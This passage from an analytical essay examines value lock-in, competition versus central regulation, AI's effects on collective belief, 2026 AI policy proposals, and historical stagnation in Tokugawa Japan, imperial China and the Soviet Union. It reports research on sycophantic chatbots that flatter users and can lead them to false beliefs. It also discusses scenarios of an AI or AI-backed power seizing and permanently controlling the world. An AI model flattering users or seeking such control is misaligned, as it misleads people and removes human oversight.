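AI can also do some of the fact-checking. In two experiments reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 2,193 American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed, and most then discussed it with an AI that argued against it. In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered confidence in the theory from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, it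 fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who discussed an unrelated subject.

Trust made less difference than the formal model would predict. Costello and colleagues pooled data from their second experiment and two earlier ones and found that the conversations still lowered belief by about 10.7 points among people whose trust in AI was well below average. People seem to respond to the evidence as well as to the apparent authority of its source, and a single trust factor does not capture this.

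This is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI will correct mistakes, but it also means that distrust gives people only limited protection from an AI that is wrong. The researchers had told their AI to argue against the theories, but a model that had picked up a false belief from its users might present evidence for it just as fluently. The corrections were also partial. In the first experiment, only 16.5% of people who had leaned towards a theory before the standard conversation leaned against it afterwards.

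Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. With one user per AI, N − 1 is 1, so the loop runs away only if the product of the two trust factors exceeds 1. If each were 0.11, the product would be only about 0.012. But a sycophantic assistant weights its user's opinions heavily, and *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes earlier work in which such a chatbot could lead even a perfectly rational user to false beliefs.

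Flattery can also affect how people treat one another. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on conflicts such as quarrels with friends or family. Participants who received responses endorsing their behaviour became less willing to repair the relationship. If personal assistants entrenched each user's views separately, individuals could stop changing their minds while society remained diverse. A measure of the group's diversity would not show this change.

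Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that whether competition between AI companies prevents a single set of beliefs from spreading depends on what the models learn from. In their model, people start with private information, then form beliefs by listening to one another and to an AI that learns from everybody. An AI trained on one community's knowledge of one topic always improves what people learn about that topic. Replacing several such AIs with one general AI always worsens learning about at least one topic.

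Rival general chatbots might not provide this benefit, because the result assumes that each AI learns from people who know its subject and has most influence among them. Models trained on much the same text do not meet that condition, and they already tend to make the same mistakes. A shared bias could even spread between people who never ask a chatbot for its opinion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a biased AI alters the messages that people send one another, and the bias grows as they keep talking.

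In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a general AI's effect on collective beliefs also depends on how much of its training data comes from each group. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the AI makes collective beliefs less accurate when more than 80% of its training weight goes to the majority, and the error increases as the groups become more segregated. Giving extra weight to the minority helps only at moderate levels of segregation.

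Developers could also slow the loop by retraining less often on people's current beliefs. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when a general AI updates too quickly, practically no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across different societies. Such choices exist when it updates slowly enough, because the AI has less chance to learn from beliefs it has just influenced. In the DeepMind model, by contrast, assistants should update quickly so that they don't hold their users back. A developer could do both by letting each assistant learn quickly about its own user while keeping that user's beliefs out of the training data for the next general model.

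## The view that competition prevents a freeze and central control causes one

Most remedies for the feedback loops between people and AI rely on a supervisor, such as a developer, a regulator or an international body. Robin Hanson thinks supervisors with worldwide reach are more likely to cause stagnation than AI itself. While rivals compete, at least one of them always has a reason to try new methods and values, and the others have to respond when the new ones work.

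In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson distinguishes two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power with fixed values could take over the world and suppress every deviation. Alternatively, many rivals could compete in a stable environment until the most competitive values had spread almost everywhere.

Hanson doubts that the takeover will happen. An AI that never dies has no advantage over rivals that never die either, so one power would have to get far ahead before anyone could copy it. Hanson thinks only "foom", in which an AI improves itself so fast that it soon outperforms all of humanity combined, could create such a lead, and he has long been sceptical of it. MacAskill says slower scenarios could also end in a takeover, but Hanson complains that MacAskill never shows how.

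Later work has partly filled that gap. For instance, an alliance between an AI company and a head of government would not need a single AI to suddenly pull far ahead of the others, though it would still have to subdue or outlast its foreign rivals.

Hanson accepts that competition might make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that they would converge much faster if central organizations or worldwide public opinion could regulate competition. He suspects that many people favour such regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in open competition. He may be right about their motives, but a regulator could also have a narrower aim, such as preventing war.

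### Decay without competition

A world government might also get worse at its job. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson distinguishes systems that keep improving, such as the biosphere and industries with many firms, from systems that decay, such as individual organisms, large programs and legal codes. As a legal code ages, its parts depend more on one another and it becomes harder to change, unless somebody simplifies the whole code, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law.

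Hanson argues, for example, that strict, globally coordinated rules greatly raised the cost of nuclear power and kept it from reaching its potential. No world government imposed these rules, but Hanson thinks national policymakers belong to an international community whose members are reluctant to stray far from the consensus. He sees the same convergence in medicine, finance and aviation. If he is right, the world's nearly two hundred sovereign states may try far fewer than two hundred different approaches to regulation.

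Nuclear power also shows that competition can be a weak force. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that many countries restrict it more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and their rivals have not forced them to stop doing so. But not every country held back. France and China built dozens of reactors after American utilities had almost stopped ordering them, and a world regulator could have prevented construction there too.

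Hanson's evidence on firms supports his argument less well. Older firms grow more slowly, but he cites research showing that a firm's risk of failing does not depend on its age. When a firm fails, other firms take over its customers. A world government would have no rivals, so people might have to live with a decaying system for a long time, or see it collapse with nothing to replace it. Hanson leaves open whether global institutions would decay like firms and empires or renew themselves like open industries.

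His later worry is almost the reverse. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that present forms of government cope poorly with large scales and would meet a lot of resistance, so a world government built on them probably wouldn't last, but a better form might. Hanson invented one called futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. If a world futarchy aimed to last as long as possible and please its residents in the meantime, Hanson thinks it might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging while humanity shrank "comfortably toward extinction".

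*Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests that past governments left room for competition partly because they were too weak to replace it. More competent governments could replace more of it, so places with good goals would improve faster and places with bad goals would decline faster. The work predicts that this variety would be useful in the long run, after a painful transition. But a single world government would have only one set of goals, good or bad, and nobody outside it could show that another set worked better.

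### Futures that nobody chose

Competition can also drive the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi calls such a future "evolutionary". His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves.

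Competition could even cause a freeze. Technology currently changes conditions too quickly for the best-adapted institutions to spread everywhere. If invention eventually stopped, the most competitive institutions would have time to displace the others, and no new technology would arise to favor different ones. This limits Hanson's case, because competition would keep values changing only while other forces kept changing what it took to succeed.

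Assadi names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future:

- a world government that bans practices which give an advantage but which people don't want
- coordination among independent powers that is strong enough to do the same
- a defensive advantage so large that each group can ignore its competitors

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability has a minimum:

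P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

The second and third probabilities assume that the earlier safeguards are missing. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers. If each probability were 70%, the minimum would be 34%. For the minimum to be 5%, each safeguard would need about a 63% chance of existing if the ones before it were missing.

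A deliberate freeze would depend on the same conditions, since a group can keep its values fixed permanently only if competitors can't punish it for doing so. If each step has a 70% chance, all deliberately chosen futures, frozen or free, would together have at most a 66% chance.

### Obstacles to stopping competition

No state has ever ruled the whole world, and international bodies mostly lack force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it thinks is building weapons, but it can't make the country stop. Conquering the world would probably require an enormous lead. By Assadi's figures, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15% today to 95%. But several countries might accelerate at about the same time,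 and even a coalition with 5% of world output could have great leverage if it had nuclear weapons.

Rivals who wanted to coordinate would have to trust one another's promises. Assadi discusses the idea that they could jointly build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce a deal automatically. A 2015 programming contest shows how this could go wrong. Contestants had to write software to check whether objects a country offered for dismantling were real nuclear weapons, and to hide a flaw in it that expert readers would miss. The winning program could approve an object with very little fissile material, so a country could have claimed credit for destroying warheads it had kept.

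People sometimes coordinate without a central power. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots, moved one spot along each day and policed the system themselves. Countries also cooperated to limit the use of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Each agreement covered only one resource or product, though. An agreement to stop competing over how people should live would be much harder to write and check.

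A strong defensive advantage is rare on Earth. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them, but this protection ended when ships improved.

### The biological case against permanent tyranny

A world government without foreign rivals would still have subjects who evolve. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller makes this point in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an online discussion prompted by MacAskill's book. As long as people reproduce, traits that help them resist or exploit the regime can spread. Dynasties change too, because genes reshuffle each generation and an exceptional ruler's children tend to be less exceptional.

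An AI ruler would not need heirs, but Miller thinks it would face a dilemma. If it stayed fixed, its subjects would eventually find its weaknesses, and it would fail like a cheetah that couldn't adapt to gazelles' new ways of escaping. If it adapted fast enough to keep up, its goals would change too, so the oppression would not be permanent.

Miller's dilemma leaves out an AI that changes its methods but not its goal. The human immune system, for example, learns to recognize new infections within weeks while still protecting the same body. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman envision a similar combination. Learning might still alter the AI's goal, but then the dilemma becomes the problem of value drift, which resets and testing might control.

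Other participants reply that a regime could interfere with evolution by engineering docile people or deciding who could have children. One of them notes that multicellular organisms have kept their cells from rebelling for hundreds of millions of years. Miller asks why rulers would keep a docile population when they could automate its work. He accepts that the result could be extinction, so his argument is a reason to doubt that a tyranny over humans would last, but not to expect freedom.

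Evolution is also slow. At 25 years per generation, a million-year tyranny would span 40,000 generations, but a thousand-year one would span only 40. Miller's challenge is to describe a system of oppression that could plausibly last more than a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years. Evolution is therefore a serious obstacle to the longest freezes but almost irrelevant to those that last a few centuries.

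### Rules that come too early

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, worries about laws that governments could pass now. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he warned that "regulation invites path dependency" and could bring about the world its supporters want to avoid. Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, but he thinks nobody understands the technology or its economics well enough yet to take big steps.

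Early rules might target rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power. They might apply to models that use a certain amount of computing power when supervising companies would work better. Ball also expects existing industries to capture a central AI regulator and use it to protect jobs.

Open-source AI is Ball's main example. If many people can obtain and build powerful models, a company worth $50 trillion is less likely to dominate everyone else. A safety law that made open models impractical could remove this protection. Ball admits that open models may be a terrible idea, but he doesn't want a law to rule them out before anyone knows.

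He makes exceptions for well-understood threats, such as quantum computers that could break current encryption, and for measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. He opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, then supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025 after newer models impressed him.

Waiting creates path dependence too. While legislators hold off, AI companies gain customers, lobbyists and government contracts, which make later rules harder to pass. A government that waited until a $50 trillion company existed might no longer be able to regulate it. Ball's warning supports rules that a legislature can easily undo better than it supports having no rules.

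### The lock-in paradox and the long reflection

MacAskill doesn't think everything can be left open. In passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Without these, he expects that the ideologies that bring the greatest military power and try to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the others.

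Germany's constitution contains a small version of this idea. Its drafters, writing after the fall of the Nazi regime, protected human dignity and the democratic character of the state from any amendment. But they also allowed the German people to replace the whole document.

MacAskill would protect certain forms of free speech, encourage political experiments and perhaps stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. Ideally, these measures would allow a "long reflection", a period in which people were safe from catastrophe and could debate what a good society would be. He thinks many centuries of this would be worthwhile before humanity did anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems.

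Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. He also objects that any power strong enough to hold back competition between nations could make its own values permanent, a risk he says MacAskill doesn't consider.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman favour stability that leaves people free to vote and to keep reflecting. For example, an institution might guarantee fair elections forever and leave every other decision to voters. That would be a lock-in by their definition but not a freeze. But somebody has to decide what counts as a fair election. AI that enforced the guarantee for a thousand years would enforce that decision too, even if people later found that it wrongly denied somebody a vote.

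### Liberal institutions instead of an ideal end state

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that people should choose good institutions instead of trying to work out the best final state of society. They defend markets and democratic government even for a far future with advanced AI and settlements in space. Their case relies partly on error correction. Voters don't need to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the people in charge.

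They cite Marx as a warning against predicting disaster from current trends. He expected industrial capitalism to push wages down and concentrate power until it reached a crisis. Democracies responded with the welfare state and measures such as the break-up of Standard Oil, and wages rose far above those of his time.

Some critics doubt that a long reflection, in which people finish reflecting before making any drastic change, would be compatible with a liberal society. At 3% growth a year, the economy would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years, so preventing drastic change would require blocking even modest growth. If reflection just means public debate, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries. A superintelligent AI might do the reflecting in an hour, but people would then either have to obey its conclusions or be free to reject them.

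Goldstein and Salib also question the starting point of *AGI and Lock-in*, an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, and they see no obvious way for one to emerge if AGI arrives in liberal democracies. Elections, separation of powers and individual rights exist to prevent such dominance, and they don't see why groups with different values would agree to give up their future chances of winning. These are good reasons to doubt that powers would merge voluntarily. They are weaker reasons to doubt that dominance could be achieved by a foreign autocracy, which no democracy's constitution restrains, or by a leader who uses AI to get around the constitution.

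The comparison between AI profits and oil wealth doesn't persuade them either. In the original theory of rentier states, the income comes from abroad, whereas the owners of private AI could pressure their government by shutting down production. If one company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government that would seize it or share out its profits. But this assumes that the government would still obey voters once it no longer needed their work, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

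Goldstein and Salib also suggest that value lock-in may not matter much, because markets can serve people well even if their values never improve. Their argument depends on measuring welfare by how well people satisfy their preferences. A regime that designed its citizens' preferences would do very well on that measure. Goldstein and Salib accept that lock-in looks more worrying if welfare consists of something else, such as friendship or art.

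Goldstein and Salib need some entrenched rules themselves, so in effect they accept a modest form of the lock-in paradox. If AIs could vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters. To prevent this, Goldstein and Salib suggest capping AIs' share of the vote or restricting their reproduction, and they think many such rules would have to be in a constitution that an ordinary majority couldn't change.

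### Two proposals from 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would create a powerful central regulator. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying it. Companies would also have to pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process. Congress has not passed the bill. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it faced "long odds" there.

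On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for AI companies to agree among themselves on limits. Under their proposal, companies would cap how far AI may exceed human ability and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The caps could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

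| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Altman and Brockman's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Who could change it | Congress and the president | The companies that agree to it |
| Whether it expires | The ban doesn't; the pause ends once the agency's rules are ready | No fixed end, but the limits can loosen in steps |
| What enforcement it needs | Monitoring of frontier AI, criminal penalties and cooperation from other countries | A shared measure, checks on rivals and a cost for cheating |

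A later Congress could repeal the ban, even though its sponsors call it permanent. The temporary pause might be harder to end. Sanders and Casar set no deadline for the agency to finish its rules, so the pause would continue by default if Congress failed to fund the agency or officials kept delaying. If the pause instead had an automatic end date that Congress could extend, those who wanted to keep the pause would have to persuade Congress to extend it.

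The agency would monitor frontier AI at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. If other countries agreed, they would need some way to inspect one another's computing centres, and Hanson fears a body with that power.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, officials would have a lot of discretion over which systems to act against, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby them. A narrower definition would reduce both the discretion and the reason to lobby.

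But the ban could also prevent the kind of freeze that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. In their scenario, a permanent institution needs AGI to preserve and enforce its values, and the bill's definition of superintelligence seems to include AGI. Without AGI, the agency would have to rely on human officials, who retire, disagree and answer to elected politicians. The bill might halt one technology for a long time, but it would be a poor way to freeze everything else, unless a government secretly kept the banned AI.

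Altman and Brockman's limits would be easier to adjust, which partly addresses Ball's concern about premature rules. However, the public would have less say, because voters can't replace the heads of AI companies as they can members of Congress. Those executives might loosen a limit because it was costing them money.

The companies would also need a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower scores are better. A single number is easy to compare, but skill at predicting text is only an indirect guide to how well a model could run a company or a police force.

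Each company would have to trust that its rivals weren't secretly training something stronger. Assadi mentions a possible solution from research on environmental treaties, in which every party deposits a large sum in advance and loses it if it cheats. This would not bind a company that never joined. A government could extend the limits to everyone, but if the leading companies still set those limits, they could use them to keep out newcomers. The agreement would then weaken the competition that Hanson relies on.

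### Whether rivalry would survive AGI

The two sides agree on a good deal. Hanson supports MacAskill's call for more political experiments, and MacAskill fears that one culture could displace the rest. They differ most over whether competition would survive AGI without a central body to protect it.

Suppose that, without a central body, one power has a probability p of winning and freezing the world. A central body would prevent this but has a probability q of causing a freeze itself, so it reduces the danger only if q is smaller than p. Caplan's estimates support Hanson, because Caplan thought a lasting tyranny much more likely under a single world state than in a world that stays divided. But he expected any breakthrough in AI to spread quickly. Someone who thinks AGI would produce a single winner should put p much higher than he did, and might prefer a world body with known rules to whatever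 the winner decided.

The value of q depends on the body's design, which is the source of the second disagreement. An organization would be far easier to undo than a world government if it had one narrow task, needed its members to renew its mandate, and allowed them to leave. Hanson himself asks whether simple, modular institutions might avoid decay. But a body that members can leave is a weak defence against a country determined to build superintelligence. If the body could force that country to stay, it might also be able to resist its members if they wanted to close it down.

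A central body's staff could refuse its orders, but AGI could remove that check by replacing them, just as it could for a dictator. A world regulator that used AI to advise its inspectors would therefore be much safer than one that replaced them with AI, though it would be slower and miss more violations.

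## What long-lived empires show about stagnation

If competition keeps societies changing, states that faced little of it should have changed less. Tokugawa Japan, China under the Ming and Qing dynasties, and the late Soviet Union are the usual examples of stagnation. Each kept the same rulers, institutions or official ideas for a long time, although popular accounts exaggerate how little else changed.

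### Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa family ruled Japan as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1868, and the political order hardly changed in that time. About 260 lords governed hereditary domains under the shogun. Birth largely decided whether a person was a warrior, a peasant or a townsman. By the early 1640s the shoguns had banned Christianity, forbidden Japanese people to travel abroad and limited European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki.

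Japan's economy kept changing. *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874* (Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the population grew from 17 million in 1600 to 31 million in 1721, while the share living in towns of at least 10,000 people doubled to nearly 13%. Income per person still rose slightly in that time, even though Japan had almost twice as many people to feed. After 1721 the population levelled off and incomes grew, partly because villages took up cottage industries. Farm output per person rose by a third between 1721 and 1846, before the country reopened to Western trade.

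Some foreign ideas also got in. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune relaxed the ban on foreign books that had nothing to do with Christianity, and in 1774 a group of physicians published a Japanese translation of a Dutch anatomy text.

Japan grew richer for a century and a half under an unchanging political order, but more slowly than north-western Europe. Japanese income per person fell from about 60% of the British level around 1600 to about a quarter by the early 1870s. Bassino and colleagues put the average error in their Tokugawa figures at about 10% either way, which is far too small to explain this relative decline.

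The shoguns protected that order partly by taking hostages. Every lord had to spend alternate years in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave his wife and heir there when he went home. Paying for two households also left him less to spend on soldiers. Many people had reasons to accept the order, since it followed more than a century of civil war.

Events abroad undermined the Tokugawa shogunate. In 1842, after learning that Britain was defeating China in the First Opium War, the government withdrew its standing order to drive off foreign ships. American warships arrived in 1853, and the treaties that followed made the shogunate look weak. The domains of Satsuma and Choshu then bought Western weapons and overthrew it. Both had been on the losing side when the Tokugawa won power in 1600, but the shoguns had let them keep their own armies, which a regime intent on lasting forever would be unlikely to do.

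### Whether Japan gave up the gun

Japan's supposed abandonment of firearms is the best-known case of a society giving up a technology. The story comes mainly from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. The book says that Japan stopped using guns after 1637 and became almost free of them.

Japanese historians have rejected this account since the 1980s, though much English-language writing on gun control still treats it as fact. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects some of their evidence. In 1687, peasants in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. One lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels after the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, and his successor gave them back in 1639. Even the "sword hunt" of 1588, before the Tokugawa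 came to power, mainly regulated who could wear swords in public as a mark of rank.

People did mostly stop shooting one another. Peasants used guns to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops, and when they took guns to a protest, they fired them only as signals. Enomoto gives several reasons for this. The government punished private violence severely, and lords who fired on their own peasants risked losing their legitimacy. Villages also decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one village refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish.

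Perrin's book describes a gun-free country, so the presence of more than a thousand guns in one domain is a significant problem for it. A text from the Nippon Foundation nevertheless complains that specialists curtly dismissed the book over a few minor errors. Part of Perrin's argument does hold up. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT), notes that the shoguns restricted the manufacture and possession of guns. Japanese gunsmiths were still making matchlocks in the early nineteenth century, about a hundred years after European armies had replaced them. Japan's guns stopped improving, probably because its armies had nobody to fight. Once they had enemies again, they modernized within about 15 years.

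### Ming and Qing China

The Ming dynasty ruled China from 1368 to 1644 and the Qing from 1644 to 1912. The most durable institution they shared was the civil service examination. From 1315 to 1905, with a few interruptions, men who wanted to become officials had to master the same Confucian texts with the same twelfth-century commentaries.

How stable imperial China looks depends on what one counts. Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, finds that emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate for more than two thousand years, half of them within ten years, which works out to nearly 7% a year. Dynasties lasted much longer, though few got past 300 years, according to Washington State University. The examination texts stayed in use for almost 600 years, and the imperial monarchy lasted, with some breaks, for more than 2,100. A rebel who overthrew the emperor and founded a new dynasty could keep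 the same examination.

Much else changed. The population rose from well under 100 million around 1400 to more than 400 million by 1850. Farmers took up maize and sweet potatoes from the Americas, imported silver became the main money for taxes and large payments, and Qing armies roughly doubled the empire's territory.

Broadberry, Guan and Li estimate in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* that income per person in China was high under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) and the Ming, then declined under the Qing. China had the highest living standards in the world under the Northern Song but had fallen behind Italy by 1300. England caught up by 1400, according to a passage from the same research that Batson (2017) quotes in *The divergence over the Great Divergence is narrowing*.

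Economic historians are still revising these figures. Broadberry and Guan (2021), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, cut the Ming estimates by an average of 13.8% and the Qing estimates by only 2.3%. This makes the Qing decline smaller but doesn't eliminate it. A fall of 30% between the two dynasties in the old figures would be about 21% in the new ones.

The examinations helped hold the system together by giving ambitious families all over the empire a reason to invest in it, but they could not protect any particular dynasty. A rebel army took Beijing in 1644, and Manchu invaders from the north-east drove it out and established Qing rule. The Qing survived two wars with European powers and the Taiping rebellion of 1850–64, which killed at least 20 million people. The court abolished the examinations in 1905, in a late attempt at reform, and a revolution ended the monarchy less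 than seven years later.

### China's turn from the sea

Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming admiral Zheng He led seven huge fleets through the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. In the popular story, the court then cancelled the voyages and China withdrew from seafaring.

The Ming court did cancel Zheng He's voyages, but they were not the beginning of an age of exploration. The historian Edward Dreyer argues in *Zheng He* (2007) that their purpose was to make foreign rulers acknowledge Chinese supremacy, and the fleets followed routes that Asian merchants already knew. The Ming ban on private overseas trade dates from 1371, more than thirty years before the first voyage, and was still in force while the state sent out its own fleets.

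Smugglers ignored the ban, and in 1567 the court gave up and licensed private trade from a port in Fujian. The early Qing emperors banned it again and even moved people away from the coast to cut off supplies to a rebel regime on Taiwan. They reopened the ports in 1684, after the rebels surrendered. Gang Zhao's *The Qing Opening to the Ocean* (2013) treats that decision as a lasting change of policy towards private trade. From 1757, European merchants could trade only at Canton, but Chinese merchants still sailed to South-East Asia.

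Chinese trade with the outside world stopped and started several times, but the loss of the state's long-range navy lasted, and China badly needed one when British steamships arrived in 1840. A single government had been able to end the navy's long voyages for the whole country, whereas Columbus could take his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

### Why Europe pulled ahead

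In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's failure to rebuild the Roman Empire made modern growth possible. He estimates that Rome ruled about four-fifths of Europe's people at its height and that no later state ruled more than about a fifth. In China, large empires kept re-forming, partly because the threat of attack from the steppe favored states that could raise big armies. European rulers had to compete for soldiers, merchants and inventors, and a bad policy in one country could not hold back the rest.

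Joel Mokyr applies a similar argument to knowledge. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he describes a market for ideas in Europe between about 1500 and 1700, in which thinkers competed to persuade an educated public that spanned borders. Political division protected them, since a writer in trouble with one ruler could move to another country or publish there. A shared network of letters and books let them still reach readers across Europe. Political division without such a network would not have had the same effect.

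China had lively scholars too. In the seventeenth century, Yan Ruoqu showed that parts of the *Book of Documents*, one of the Confucian classics, were forgeries. But the forged chapters stayed in the curriculum because the state ran the examination and had no competitor. Mokyr's explanation fits this episode well, but it is hard to test more generally because nobody can measure how competitive a market for ideas was in 1650.

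In *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973), Mark Elvin explains China's technological stagnation without assuming a lack of curiosity. By the eighteenth century, he argues, Chinese farmers were getting about as much from their land as they could without modern science, and population growth was using up most of the surplus. Labour became cheap while materials stayed expensive. For example, a machine that costs ten sacks of rice a year and replaces one worker is worth buying if the worker earns twelve sacks, but not if the worker earns eight. People could therefore behave sensibly and still have no reason to change their methods. Elvin calls this a high-level equilibrium trap and thinks that breaking it took Western technology.

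The decline in Qing incomes fits his account. Cambridge University Press's summary of *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* also links the decline to rapid population growth, which left less land for each person. Japan's history suggests that the trap was not the only obstacle to industrialization. Its population stopped growing after 1721 and its incomes rose, yet it did not industrialize until the shogunate had fallen.

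Kenneth Pomeranz doubts that China was stagnant before the nineteenth century. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), he compares England with the lower Yangzi region, the richest part of China, instead of with the whole empire. He finds similar living standards and similarly free markets until well into the eighteenth century. Both regions were running short of land and fuel. England escaped these shortages because it had colonies across the Atlantic and coal near its industries. He calculates that by 1830 Britain would have needed about 23 million acres of pasture to replace its American cotton with home-grown wool. On this view, China's institutions were not much worse than Europe's, but its geography was less favorable.

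The newer income estimates fall between the two positions. Broadberry and colleagues conclude that by 1750 the gap was already too large for differences between China's regions to explain. The summary from Cambridge University Press dates the divergence to about 1700, earlier than Pomeranz and his allies first claimed but later than older Eurocentric historians thought. An early gap weakens the case that coal and colonies were decisive. It doesn't help us choose between Elvin, Mokyr and Scheidel, because all three would expect an early gap.

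Division alone was not enough. India had many rival states for long periods but did not industrialize first. Tokugawa Japan had about 260 domains, but a shogun kept them from fighting. Still, if Scheidel and Mokyr are even partly right, a world state could slow invention without banning anything, because inventors and critics would have nowhere else to go.

### The late Soviet Union

The Soviet case was much shorter. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, described the preceding years as a period of stagnation, and the term came to refer to the rule of Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982. Brezhnev offered senior officials secure careers, and many kept their jobs until they died. By the early 1980s, the average age in the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, was around 70. Official doctrine also changed little.

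Soviet economic growth slowed but did not stop. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that income per person grew by more than 3% a year between 1950 and 1973 but by less than 1% a year between 1973 and 1990. Relative to the American level, it fell from about 36% to about 30% over the second period. Life expectancy for Soviet men dropped by three or four years between the mid-1960s and 1980, which is rare for an industrial country at peace.

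Private life changed more than public life. Millions of families moved from shared housing into their own flats, and a large black market supplied what the shops did not. In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005), the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak describes a Soviet generation that repeated official phrases without thinking much about their meaning. Hardly any of them expected the system to end, but many found they were not surprised when it did. A political system can therefore seem permanent to almost everyone living in it a few years before it disappears.

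The party's control over every important appointment and its oil revenue kept the system in place. World oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74 and jumped again at the end of the decade, so the government could import grain and put off reform. Prices collapsed in 1986.

By then Brezhnev and his two successors had all died within 28 months, and the Politburo had chosen Gorbachev, who was 54. He relaxed censorship, allowed partly competitive elections and refused to send troops to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe. A coup by hard-liners failed in August 1991, and by the end of December the Soviet Union no longer existed. Of the three cases, this one best fits Caplan's emphasis on succession. No foreign army was involved, though comparison with richer countries did a lot to discredit the old policies.

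### How long empires last

Three famous cases can illustrate an argument but can't provide an exit rate. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) uses 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, with dates compiled by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. They lasted about 220 years on average, as Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reports, and their lifespans roughly follow this formula:

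P(lasting at least t years) = e^(−t/220)

Under the formula, an empire has the same chance of falling every year, about 0.45%. One that has lasted 200 years is therefore as likely to fall next year as one that has lasted 20. Statisticians call such a process memoryless.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeats the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years and gets the same shape, with a mean lifespan of 298 years, which implies an exit rate of about 0.34% a year. A standard test found no significant difference between the data and the formula. But the test is too easy to pass, because Ciliberti estimated the formula's average from the same data, and he notes that passing it does not prove the formula right.

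By these figures, the famous examples of stagnation were not especially long-lived. The Tokugawa, Ming and Qing regimes each lasted 265 to 276 years, slightly less than Ciliberti's average. At Arbesman's rate, about 30% of empires would reach 265 years.

### Whether states grow more fragile with age

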